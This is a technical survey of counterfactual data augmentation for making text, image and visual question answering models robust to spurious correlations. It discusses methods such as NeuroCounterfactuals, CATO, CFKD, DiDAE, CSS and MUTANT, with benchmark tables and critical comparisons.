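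Word replacement ignores context. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) report that the method turned a sentence saying that a film tried to show how racism was bad into one saying that "racism was best". They argue that even minimal edits that make sense are too limited. They also discuss Polyjuice (Wu and colleagues, 2021), another generator that makes small changes but lets the user choose their type. Polyjuice does not aim for a particular label, so people have to label its output. Joshi and He recommend this division of labour, in which a generator supplies varied edits and people label them.

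### Giving up minimal edits

Howard and colleagues drop the requirement that an edit be small. Their method first picks out phrases that show what a sentence is about, such as "film" or "plot devices", using a database of everyday concepts. It then has a language model write a new sentence that contains all of them. They use two versions of GPT-2, one trained only on positive film reviews and one only on negative ones, and the version with the opposite sentiment does the writing. The search looks for the sentence with the highest value of

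probability under the language model − λ · (number of required phrases missing)

with λ large enough that leaving out a phrase rarely pays. The new sentence can start with just the first word of the original or with its longest neutral opening. Given a sentence that calls a film maybe the worst comedy spoof ever made, the method wrote that it was maybe the best in a long time.

In one comparison, Howard and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and used 2,203 counterfactuals from each source. They trained RoBERTa on single sentences from film reviews and averaged its accuracy (in per cent) over 30 runs:

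| Source of counterfactuals | Human-edited film reviews | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Wang and Culotta | 94.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, first word kept | 93.4 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral opening kept | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human edits | 96.1 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

On the three out-of-distribution tests, the looser rewrites did better than word replacement, and on Amazon and Yelp they matched or slightly beat human edits. But all the gains were small. The best automatic method added about 1 point on tweets, 0.2 on Yelp and 1.5 on Amazon. Human edits added at most 2.4 points and slightly lowered accuracy on Yelp. BERT gained more in the balanced tests by Kaushik and colleagues, but RoBERTa is a stronger model and had more training examples here, so it had less room to improve.

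The labels of automatic edits are also unreliable. Howard and colleagues read 50 rewrites from each source without knowing which method had produced them. The sentiment had changed as intended in 46% of the rewrites that kept a neutral opening, 40% of those that kept only the first word and 28% of Wang and Culotta's. They therefore did not confirm the intended label for more than half of the rewrites from each source, but they counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, so not every failure has a clearly wrong label.

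It is surprising that such data help. Part of the benefit may come from the language models, which had been trained on another collection of labelled film reviews. Their rewrites can therefore add information that the original training data did not contain, so a training set that includes them may hold more information than one of the same size without them.

Some similarity to the original still matters. When the researchers removed the required phrases, so that the model simply wrote a new sentence with the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. Among the rewrites that contained the phrases, those closest to the originals gave slightly better results on tweets and Amazon reviews. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 raised accuracy on film reviews edited by experts, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off.

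### Changing the spurious feature instead

All the methods so far change causal features and reverse the label. Another option is to change the spurious feature and keep the label. In the worked example, an editor would turn a positive review of a romance into an equally positive review of a horror film. This would break the link between genre and label but preserve the label's links with the opinions of the acting and the plot. If the editor overlooked a causal feature, it would still keep its link with the label.

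Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply this idea to medical notes. Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular doctors, so a classifier that should diagnose the condition may learn to recognise a doctor's writing style. It then fails in another hospital. Their method, CATO, estimates how every other caregiver would have written each note and trains the classifier on all versions with the original diagnosis. For N notes and K caregivers, it minimises

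(1/NK) Σ loss(prediction for note i in the style of caregiver c, diagnosis i), summed over all notes and caregivers

In one version of the method, a large language model rewrites the note using example notes by the caregiver whose style it should imitate. If a doctor mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a model that imitates her notes may add a high reading for a patient who never had one. To avoid this, CATO selects examples from patients with similar records, including the same diagnosis, so that differences between the notes reflect the writer rather than the patient.

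Feder and colleagues also propose a way to check the rewrites without having people read them. They hold back some real notes by each caregiver and use a statistical test to compare these with notes rewritten in that caregiver's style, for patients with similar records. If the two groups differ clearly, the rewriting has failed. Wang and Culotta had no such check, and Howard and colleagues had to read a sample by hand. But Feder and colleagues' test compares groups of notes, so it can't confirm that any single rewrite preserved the symptoms the diagnosis depends on.

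Feder and colleagues report that CATO improved out-of-distribution accuracy compared with training algorithms designed to ignore such spurious features. Its guarantees assume that the hospital records everything that affects both who treats a patient and what the note says. The developer also has to know or suspect the spurious feature in advance, in this case writing style. Kaushik's editors, by contrast, did not need to be told that "horror" was a problem, because they left the word alone whenever they rewrote an opinion.

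## Can counterfactual images repair an image classifier?

A program that edits photographs can't label the results the way a person editing a review can, so researchers get the labels in one of two ways. They either compose each image from parts whose classes they already know, or have a generator change a photograph and use a teacher to judge whether the class changed. Classifiers trained on either kind of image have become more robust in tests, but in most tests of the second approach, the teacher was a model already trained on data without the spurious correlation.

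### Pictures composed from parts

Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can learn to label a picture "cow" because of the grass. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) tried to break such links by generating an object's shape, its texture and the background separately. One network draws a mask that is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside it, a second draws the texture, and a third draws the background. A fixed formula then takes the texture where the mask is close to 1 and the background where it is close to 0, as COIN does with redrawn and original images.

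During their training, these three networks all receive the same class, and their combined image has to match one from an existing image generator. Afterwards, each network receives its own randomly chosen class, so the result might be an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in front of a diving scene. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion such combinations.

These pictures don't need manual labels, because the class of the shape is the class given to the shape network. Sauer and Geiger train a classifier with separate outputs that predict the classes of the shape, the texture and the background. The three classes vary independently in the composed pictures, so the background doesn't help to predict the shape, and the classifier learns to predict the shape without using it.

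They tested the method on ImageNet and on handwritten digits whose colour or texture matched the label in at least 90% of the training images. They report that the composed pictures made classifiers more accurate on out-of-distribution tests and slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. On ImageNet they used equal numbers of real and composed pictures. Fewer composed pictures gave worse results, and more only slowed training.

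According to Zhou, Wu and Ng's *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (2023), Chang and colleagues generated both factual and counterfactual images in 2021 to weaken the link between background and label, and achieved higher accuracy on several difficult datasets.

Separating objects from backgrounds assumes that the background is spurious. Images made this way would not help with a classifier that uses sex to predict hair colour, since no mask separates a person's sex from the rest of a portrait. Zhou and colleagues also object that training on many additional images is slow. Their method needs no new images because it changes the internal features that a network computes for an existing one. For a picture of a dog in water, it shifts the features towards a class that the image resembles for the wrong reason, such as "drake", while keeping the label "dog". A formula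 approximates the effect of infinitely many such shifts. They report better robustness on image and text datasets, but a person cannot check by looking at the shifted features whether they still represent a dog.

### Using the classifier's own counterfactuals

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) doesn't require the developer to name the spurious feature in advance. It searches for counterfactuals of an existing classifier and uses the ones that reveal a mistake as training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. CFKD repeats four steps:

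1. A search changes each training image until the classifier predicts the other class.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the causal feature changed.
3. If it didn't, the changed image joins the training data with the original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 500 blond people, of whom 490 are women, and 500 people with other hair colours, of whom 490 are men. A classifier can label 98% of these portraits correctly using only the person's sex. If we ask for a "non-blond" version of a blond woman, the search may return a blond man, because changing the sex is enough to change the classifier's output. The teacher labels this picture "blond", since the hair is still blond, and it is added to the training data. In the same way, a dark-haired man may become a dark-haired woman, who keeps the label "non-blond".

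If CFKD adds 400 pictures of each kind, sex matches the label in 980 of 1,800 portraits, or 54%, so it is of little use for predicting the label. Each added picture keeps its label and changes only features that shouldn't affect it, so this training avoids the harm that incomplete edits can do to overlooked causal features.

When the search darkens the woman's hair, the true class changes, so the classifier is right to change its output. CFKD, as described in the paper's text, adds such pictures under their new label, but its pseudocode leaves them out, as does the later version that uses DiDAE.

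The developer also has to choose the best classifier from the rounds of retraining. Accuracy on ordinary validation images favours a classifier that still uses the spurious feature. Bender and colleagues instead measure *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the classifier stops relying on sex, the search has to change the hair, and feedback accuracy rises.

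### The main test

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks:

- *Squares*: classify the brightness of a small square when the brightness of the background goes with the label.
- *Smiles*: recognise smiling when a copyright tag in the corner is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- *Hair*: recognise blond hair when few of the blond people are men.
- *Tumours*: find cancer in tissue images when the hospital that supplied an image goes with the diagnosis.
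- *Follicles*: distinguish two stages of growth in follicles from rat ovaries, which biologists do by the layers of cells. Size alone matches the stage in 82% of the 1,507 images.

The first four tasks used 1,000 images and a correlation parameter of 0.96. With equally common classes, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of images, so it does not match in only about 20.

The measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the groups formed by each class with and without the spurious feature. A classifier that predicts hair color from sex alone gets all blond women and dark-haired men right, and all blond men and dark-haired women wrong. It therefore scores 50%, though it would score 98% on test data where sex and hair color are as strongly linked as in the training data.

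Most of the competing methods need group labels, meaning labels for each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature. GroupDRO trains the classifier to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) refits only the network's last layer, using a small set with the same number of images from each group.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the labels to find a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes this direction from the representation of every image, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that P-ClArC works well only if the causal and spurious directions are roughly at right angles. If the direction for "male"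 overlaps with the one for "dark hair", removing the first also removes part of the second.

The table shows average group accuracy in per cent. DiffAug adds images that a diffusion model has altered at random, without using the classifier to choose the changes.

| Task | Original classifier | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
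| Smiles | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumours | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the best result on four of the five tasks, and RR-ClArC had the best result on the fifth, tumours. Bender and colleagues describe CFKD's lead on the four as wide, but on hair it was only 1.6 points ahead of DFR, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

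The small number of exceptions probably explains why DFR barely helped on squares. If 20 of 1,000 images are exceptions, each of the two smaller groups has about ten, so a balanced set can contain only about 40 images. CFKD can produce hundreds of new images for these groups. It even improved the classifier when the correlation was complete and the two groups were empty, a setting where DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used.

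CFKD also helped when the correlation parameter was zero, so there was no planted correlation to remove. Bender and colleagues infer that it corrected the classifier's use of other, unknown spurious features. But the teacher in this experiment had learned from additional data, which may explain some of the improvement.

The gains were smaller for models that started out better. On tumours, the small network in the table, which was trained from scratch, gained 23.4 points. Bender and colleagues also built classifiers on UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2% when they kept UNI frozen, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when they trained it further. Training on edited sentence pairs had also helped RoBERTa less than BERT.

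### What the controls rule out

CFKD adds both images and a teacher's judgement to the training data. To separate their effects, Bender and colleagues tried four teachers on squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The first was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the spurious link. The second was a person who looked at each pair of images and chose whether to keep the counterfactual. The third was a program that used a map of the causal region to check where the image had changed. The fourth kept or discarded images at random.

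The first three teachers improved the classifier, the oracle most, while the random teacher reduced it to chance level. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not the additional images. The experiment shows that wrong labels can ruin a classifier, but it doesn't show what extra images with correct labels would do on their own.

DiffAug is a better test of that. It did not change accuracy on hair, tumours or follicles, and raised it by about 4 points on squares. On smiles it added 12 points, compared with 28 for CFKD, so random changes may account for a good part of the benefit on that task.

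Another control replaced SCE, the search method that CFKD normally uses, with earlier ones. The figures are again average group accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Original classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Tumours | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE did as well as SCE on smiles, where the copyright tag is small and confined to a corner. On tumours, only SCE improved the classifier, while DiME and FastDiME made it worse. CFKD can correct only the mistakes the search finds. If the search mostly finds faint adversarial changes, the classifier learns to ignore those and keeps relying on the hospital's stain.

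### Repairs with DiDAE

The paper on DiDAE reports improvements as *Gain*, which Bender and colleagues define as the share of the distance to perfect average group accuracy that a repair closes:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

On hair, for example, CFKD with SCE raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1%. This closed 6.4 of the 27.3 points between the original accuracy and 100%, a Gain of 23.4%. Gain can be used to compare classifiers that start at different accuracies, but it can make a small improvement look large if the classifier was already accurate.

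Each search method in the next table supplied 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation, followed by one round of retraining. The correlation was as strong as in the main test for squares and hair, and complete for tumours. The figures are Gains in per cent:

| Search method | Squares | Hair | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
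| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

DiDAE did best on hair, where its Gain varied by only 2.3 points between four runs, although SCE's figure comes from a single run. DiDAE's lead on tumours is less certain, because its results varied by 10 points. SCE was better on squares. The square and its background occupy separate parts of the image, which suits SCE because it restores the original wherever a change is slight. A person's sex affects the whole face, which favours DiDAE's edits along a single direction.

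Earlier results from the same team suggest treating the weaker methods' figures with caution. In the paper that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues used nearly the same measure, the share of errors that a repair removes. The table compares its results on squares with those of the other two papers, after conversion of the CFKD paper's accuracies to Gain:

| Search method | SCE paper | CFKD paper | DiDAE paper |
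|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE's results are stable across these papers, but FastDiME went from slightly harmful to very useful, and DiME went from useless to nearly as good as FastDiME. The experiments may have used different settings. Chance also plays a part, since ACE's Gain of 38.8 is an average over four runs with an equally large standard deviation. A failure in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence that a method can't repair a classifier.

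The results above are for a separate network trained from scratch. DiDAE worked better when the classifier was a linear model that read the same internal representation DiDAE edits, with the Gain rising to 84.7% on squares and 70.6% on hair. Removing the spurious direction from the representation and retraining the linear model achieved Gains of only 53.4% and 22.6%. Bender and colleagues explain that a large pretrained network stores a concept such as sex in several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves traces in the others, whereas training on counterfactual images makes the classifier ignore the concept wherever it appears.

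### If the teacher already knows the answer

Most of these results relied on the oracle teacher, a classifier trained on data from which the spurious link had been removed. A hospital with such data could train its diagnostic model on them directly and would not need to repair it. The teacher's judgements also gave CFKD information that the competing group-based methods could not use, although Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage in the main test because those methods received perfect group labels.

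The oracle is useful because it can stand in for a person. Most people can tell whether someone in a portrait still has blond hair, and an oracle gives the same answer quickly and reproducibly. Judging whether a tissue image still shows a tumour is harder and would require a pathologist. The person in the CFKD paper judged only synthetic squares, where the correct answer is obvious, so the result shows that the procedure can work with a human teacher, but not how well it would work with a tired expert and ambiguous images.

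Human judgement also takes time. Checking 1,000 counterfactuals is tedious but possible for one classifier, and infeasible for many. With DiDAE, a person can label directions instead of images. The person looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs for one direction, such as "more male", and decides once whether that direction changes the class. The decision applies to every counterfactual made along that direction, including those for other classifiers, as long as DiDAE uses the same encoder.

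On squares, one label per direction worked as well as the oracle, with a Gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2%. On hair, the Gain fell by about a third, from 32.7% to 20.9%, with both figures from single runs. The lower Gain was still better than FastDiME's result with an oracle. An edit meant to change only sex sometimes changes the hair as well, and a single label for the whole direction can't exclude those pictures.

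Two details weaken this reply. The researchers who labelled the directions had planted the spurious features themselves, so they knew what to look for. In the hair task, DiDAE's two directions came from labels for blondness and sex in the training portraits. These labels contain the same information as the group labels that CFKD is supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who doesn't suspect that sex matters would not have prepared a direction for it.

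Bender and colleagues tried a more realistic procedure on ImageNet photographs. They took a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, not fitted to their classifiers, and ranked the directions by verified flips. The first author then marked the spurious ones, without an oracle. For the classifier distinguishing fireboats from lifeboats, retraining raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on boats without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, as expected if the classifier had relied on the jet.

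They had planted that spurious feature, but a second classifier was trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. The ranking suggested that it used railway tracks, and a repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%. However, the test set contained only 28 freight cars with tracks, and the classifier had misclassified one of them before the repair. Correcting that one error would raise the average by 0.9 points, so it could account for the whole improvement.

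None of these experiments compares CFKD with other uses of the teacher's time. A person who can judge 1,000 edited portraits can also label 1,000 new ones, and edited sentence pairs usually did no better than the same number of new pairs. New portraits might be the better choice if some of them show blond men. Counterfactual images have a clearer advantage when blond men are missing from every available source, or when new images are hard to get, as with rare diseases. Even then, the generator must be able to produce the missing cases. For tissue images, Bender and colleagues found that a decoder trained from scratch on about 1,000 samples did not produce realistic enough images, so they used one pretrained on other tissue images.

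### Attempts to reproduce the results

Delzer and Bender again compared CFKD with GroupDRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, this time with little training data and strong correlations. They also kept the correlation in the validation data, as would happen in practice, which leaves few examples of the smaller groups for choosing a method's settings. They found CFKD the most consistently effective of the five. Both also worked on the 2025 CFKD study, so this is not an independent replication.

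They tested each method that needs group labels twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image and clusters similar heatmaps to group images on which the classifier uses the same feature. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. The competing methods therefore also depend on information that a developer may not have, so CFKD's reliance on a teacher is less of a disadvantage than it first appears.

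Delzer and Bender knew of no independent benchmark that included CFKD. Other researchers have compared many earlier methods for removing spurious correlations, often with mixed results, and sometimes found that ordinary training did just as well. Those methods had looked better in the papers that introduced them, so independent tests of CFKD may well find smaller gains.

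## How are counterfactual samples used to train visual question answering models?

In VQA, the tendency to answer from the wording of a question alone is called a language prior. Goyal (2017) found that the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Counterfactual VQA* that answering "tennis" to every question about a sport was right about 40% of the time in an early dataset.

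Between 2019 and 2021, several teams added counterfactual samples to VQA training data to weaken these priors. Their scores are now outdated because they come from networks far smaller than current vision-language models.

### A benchmark that moves the usual answers

Ordinary tests don't expose language priors. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged two existing datasets into VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors"). They pooled the questions, grouped those with the same first few words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data.

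Suppose there are 1,000 questions starting "What sport", of which 400 have the answer "tennis", 250 "surfing", 200 "baseball" and 150 "skiing". After a random split, a model that always answers "tennis" is right about 40% of the time. If the tennis and surfing questions go into the training data and the rest into the test data, "tennis" is the answer to 62% of the training questions and none of the test questions. A model that recognises baseball in a photograph can still answer correctly if it has learned the word from other kinds of question. To make this possible, Agrawal and colleagues chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible. In VQA-CP v2, the version most later papers use, the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

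Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scored 32.06% on the ordinary dataset, VQA v2, and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The second figure is above zero because people disagree on the answers. Ten people answer each question, and a model gets full credit for any answer that at least three of them gave and partial credit for one that only one or two gave. *AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021) states this rule as a formula.

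Every existing model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the new split. The accuracy of the winner of a 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.71% to 36.33%. In the first version of VQA-CP, the answer to "Is there a" questions is mostly "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and accuracy on them dropped by about 70%.

Agrawal and colleagues made three more splits with different random seeds. Their model beat an older one on all four splits, but its lead varied from 4.8 to 11.1 points. Later papers mostly report results on only the official split, so small differences between methods may not hold on other splits.

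### UpDn and the question-only branch

Most of the methods build on UpDn ("bottom-up top-down"), a network from 2018. An object detector finds 36 regions in the photograph and turns each into a list of numbers. A second network turns the words of the question into numbers. UpDn then weights the regions by their relevance to the question and gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. Its accuracy is 63.48% on VQA v2 and 39.74% on VQA-CP v2.

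One way to weaken the prior is to train UpDn together with a question-only branch, a small network that never receives the image. The training loss depends on a combination of the two networks' answers. Developers discard the branch after training, so UpDn alone answers the test questions.

The simplest formula, called a product of experts, multiplies the two networks' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the branch gives "tennis" 90% and "baseball" 10% for a "What sport" question, while UpDn gives each 50%. The combined probabilities are then 90% and 10%. This is nearly correct if the right answer is "tennis", so UpDn's scores receive only a small correction, but the correction is nine times as large if the right answer is "baseball". UpDn therefore learns mostly from questions that the branch gets wrong using the wording alone.

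RUBi, from 2019, multiplies UpDn's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 that the branch produces. LMH, which Clark and colleagues introduced the same year, learns how much weight to give the branch on each question. It also penalizes the branch for spreading its probability evenly over the answers, since an even spread would not change the combined prediction.

### Hiding the green tie

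These methods change how much a model learns from each sample but add no new samples. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) adds samples by hiding the part of the image or question that matters most. Its method, CSS, can be combined with any of the models above.

Take the man with the green tie and the question "What colour is the man's tie?" CSS first trains the model on the original sample. Half the time, it then makes a counterfactual image as follows:

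1. It keeps only the detected objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer. The tie, the shirt and the man might remain, while the chair drops out.
2. It computes the gradient of the probability of "green" with respect to each object's list of numbers, and adds up the entries. A high total means that the object contributes strongly to the answer.
3. It turns the totals into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and divides by the sum. It then selects the smallest set of objects whose shares add up to more than 65%.
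4. It removes these objects from the model's input and keeps everything else.
5. It assigns new answers, using the model's own output for the selected objects alone.

If the totals are 2 for the tie, 0.5 for the shirt and 0 for the man, the shares are 74%, 16% and 10%, so CSS hides only the tie. If the tie's total were 1.5, its share would be 63%, and CSS would hide the shirt as well. The model represents each object as a list of numbers, so CSS can hide an object by leaving out its list, without editing the photograph.

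In the last step, CSS gives the model only the tie, without the rest of the picture. If "green" is among the model's top answers, the tie was probably enough to answer the question, so "green" can't be the label once the tie is hidden. CSS then removes "green" from the list of correct answers and adds nothing in its place, because a picture without the tie gives no reason to answer "red" or "blue" either. Training therefore lowers the model's score for "green" without raising the score of any other answer.

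The predictions of the model being trained thus determine its own training labels. If the model can't answer from the tie alone, CSS treats the selected objects as the wrong ones and keeps the label "green". When the selection was right and the model made a mistake, the new sample trains it to answer "green" without any evidence.

In the other half of cases, CSS hides a word. It computes each word's contribution in the same way but leaves the opening words, such as "what colour", untouched. Hiding only the most important of the remaining words worked best. In this example, the question becomes "What colour is the man's …?" To choose the label, CSS tests whether the model can answer from just the opening words and "tie". The label is again "not green", but it is less reliable than the one for the image because the tie is still visible and may be what the incomplete question is about.

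### The gains depend on the base model

Chen and colleagues added CSS to four models and reported these accuracies on VQA-CP v2, in per cent:

| Base model | Without CSS | Hidden words only | Hidden objects only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 40.05 | 40.98 | 41.16 |
| Product of experts | 39.86 | 40.73 | 49.65 | 48.32 |
| RUBi | 45.23 | 46.31 | 46.00 | 46.67 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 56.66 | 58.23 | 58.95 |

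The 52.45% for LMH comes from their own rerun. Its published score was 52.05%, so CSS added 6.5 or 6.9 points, depending on the baseline. CSS added only 1.5 points to plain UpDn, which has no question-only branch. But having that branch isn't enough to make CSS effective, because RUBi has one and gained no more than UpDn.

Most of LMH's improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 69.81% to 84.37%. On questions whose answers were neither yes-or-no nor numbers, accuracy rose from 45.54% to 48.21%. However, CSS reduced LMH's accuracy on the ordinary dataset, VQA v2, from 61.64% to 59.91%.

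### Contrastive training

A label such as "not green" gives the model little to learn from. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) extends CSS by also training the model to distinguish original samples from altered ones.

The new version first refines the samples. Detected regions often overlap, so part of a hidden tie may still be visible in the region for the shirt. The new version therefore also hides any region that overlaps a selected object by at least 60%. It also replaces the all-or-nothing label with 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer when it receives only the selected objects. If the model assigns "green" a probability of 0.9 from the tie alone, the target for "green" falls to 0.1 when the tie is hidden.

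The main addition is a contrastive loss, which trains a model to treat some pairs of samples alike and others differently. Each original sample gets a partner with the same type of question and the same answer. If the answer is "green", the partner might be a photograph of a green car with the question "What colour is the car?" The original also gets four negatives, samples for which "green" should no longer be the answer. The first is the partner with its important objects hidden, and the second is the partner with its important word hidden. The third is a randomly chosen question of the same type with a different answer, and the fourth pairs a question with a random image.

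The "global" version of the loss compares the model's scores for all answers. It falls as the scores for the original become more like the partner's and less like the negatives'. The "local" version considers only the probability of the right answer:

loss = −log [ e^p / (e^p + Σ pₙ · e^(pₙ)) ]

Here p is the probability of "green" for the original sample, and pₙ is its probability for each negative. If p is 0.8 and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 for all four negatives, the loss is 1.26. If the probability for each negative is 0.1 instead, the loss is 0.18. A model that answers from the question alone gives similar probabilities whether or not the tie is visible, so it can't get a low loss.

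With the local loss, plain UpDn rose from 39.68% to 56.55% on VQA-CP v2. Counterfactual samples can therefore help a model without a question-only branch, even though CSS alone gave a weak result there. LMH did better with the global loss (61.66%) than with the local one (55.38%). Chen and colleagues explain that LMH has already lowered its scores for the usual answers, so a loss that only lowers them further is less useful.

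In the same paper, LMH with the global loss scored 60.74% using only the two randomly composed negatives and 61.13% using only the two counterfactual ones. Choosing the objects and words carefully therefore added only 0.39 points over random mismatches.

The other result comes from GQA-OOD, an out-of-distribution test that measures accuracy on answers that are rare for their kind of question. The local loss raised plain UpDn's accuracy by almost 17 points on VQA-CP v2, but only from 42.90% to 43.37% on these rare answers. LMH on its own scored 40.73%, worse than plain UpDn. Much of the improvement on VQA-CP v2 therefore seems to be specific to that benchmark.

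### Edits with known answers

If an edit determines the new answer, the edited sample can be labelled with that answer. In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) automatically produced about 680,000 such samples from the VQA-CP v2 training data.

To make counterfactual images, a program removes one or more objects from a photograph, using outlines that people had drawn around them, and fills the gaps by inpainting. Agarwal and colleagues had used a similar method to test models. If a photograph shows three dogs, removing one changes the answer to "How many dogs are there?" from "3" to "2". Removing all three changes the answer to "Is there a dog?" from "yes" to "no".

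For questions about colour, the program inverts the colours of the object. A yellow banana has high red and green values and a low blue value, so inverting them makes it blue. The label also changes to "blue", so a model can't get the correct answer from the usual colour of bananas.

Almost three-quarters of the samples have edited questions. For example, "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the lady not holding the baby?" or "Is the cat holding the baby?", and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The program also blanks out words, as CSS does. When this leaves "How many … are there?", the new label is "number", because the answer must still be a number but can't be determined.

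Gokhale and colleagues then added three components to the training:

- *Answer projection* places answers and inputs in a shared space, where answers with similar meanings lie close together.
- *Type exposure* predicts the type of question and allows every answer of the right kind, for example all colours, however rare it is in the training data.
- *Pairwise consistency* compares the model's answers before and after an edit. Their similarity has to match the similarity of the two correct answers.

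On VQA-CP v2, the new samples alone raised plain UpDn's accuracy from 39.74% to 50.16%, and all three components together raised it to 61.72%. The samples alone helped most with counting questions, where accuracy rose from 11.93% to 35.87%. The accuracy of LXMERT, a network already trained on a large collection of images and text, rose from 46.23% to 59.69% with the samples alone and to 69.52% with all three components.

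MUTANT's samples alone improved UpDn about seven times as much as CSS did. A plausible reason is that MUTANT's labels state the new answer, but the two methods also differ in the number and kind of edits they make, and MUTANT needs hand-drawn outlines while CSS does not. Nobody has compared the two kinds of label on the same edits.

CSS worked best with LMH, but adding LMH to MUTANT lowered UpDn's accuracy from 61.72% to 55.38%. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that LMH also suppresses useful links between questions and answers, such as the one between "What sport" and the names of sports.

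### Pairs and generated alternatives

Most training methods treat an original and its edited version as two separate samples. Teney and colleagues proposed in 2020 to use the difference between them as well, in a method called gradient supervision. If x is the original and x′ an edited version with a different answer, the difference x′ − x shows which features should matter. The method adds a term to the loss:

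1 − cosine of the angle between the model's gradient at x and (x′ − x)

Suppose an input has one number for the colour of the tie and one for the chair, and the edit changes only the tie, so the difference is (1, 0). A model with the gradient (1, 2) responds twice as strongly to the chair as to the tie, and the extra loss is 0.55. A model with the gradient (2, 0) does not respond to the chair, and the extra loss is zero. The edited pairs thus train the model not to respond to the chair, even when the chair never changes in the training data.

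Gokhale and colleagues note that Teney's team edited images by simple masking or inpainting. According to figures that Niu and colleagues collected, the team's method scored 46.8% on VQA-CP v2 and 62.4% on questions distributed like its training data.

Abbasnejad and colleagues, also in 2020, generated their samples with a causal model in Pearl's sense. Their method generates versions of the question or image that might have occurred under an intervention, rather than hiding or recolouring a particular object, and trains the VQA model on these as well as the originals. Niu and colleagues list its score on VQA-CP v2 as 42.12%, only 2.4 points above plain UpDn.

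### Subtracting the effect of the question

Niu and colleagues object that adding training samples defeats the purpose of VQA-CP, which is to test whether a model can avoid a prior that is present in its training data. This is a strong objection because the added samples can remove that prior. For example, if all training questions of one type have the answer "yes", the test questions of that type have the answer "no". Removing objects from training images adds the missing "no" answers to the training data, so the data no longer contains the prior.

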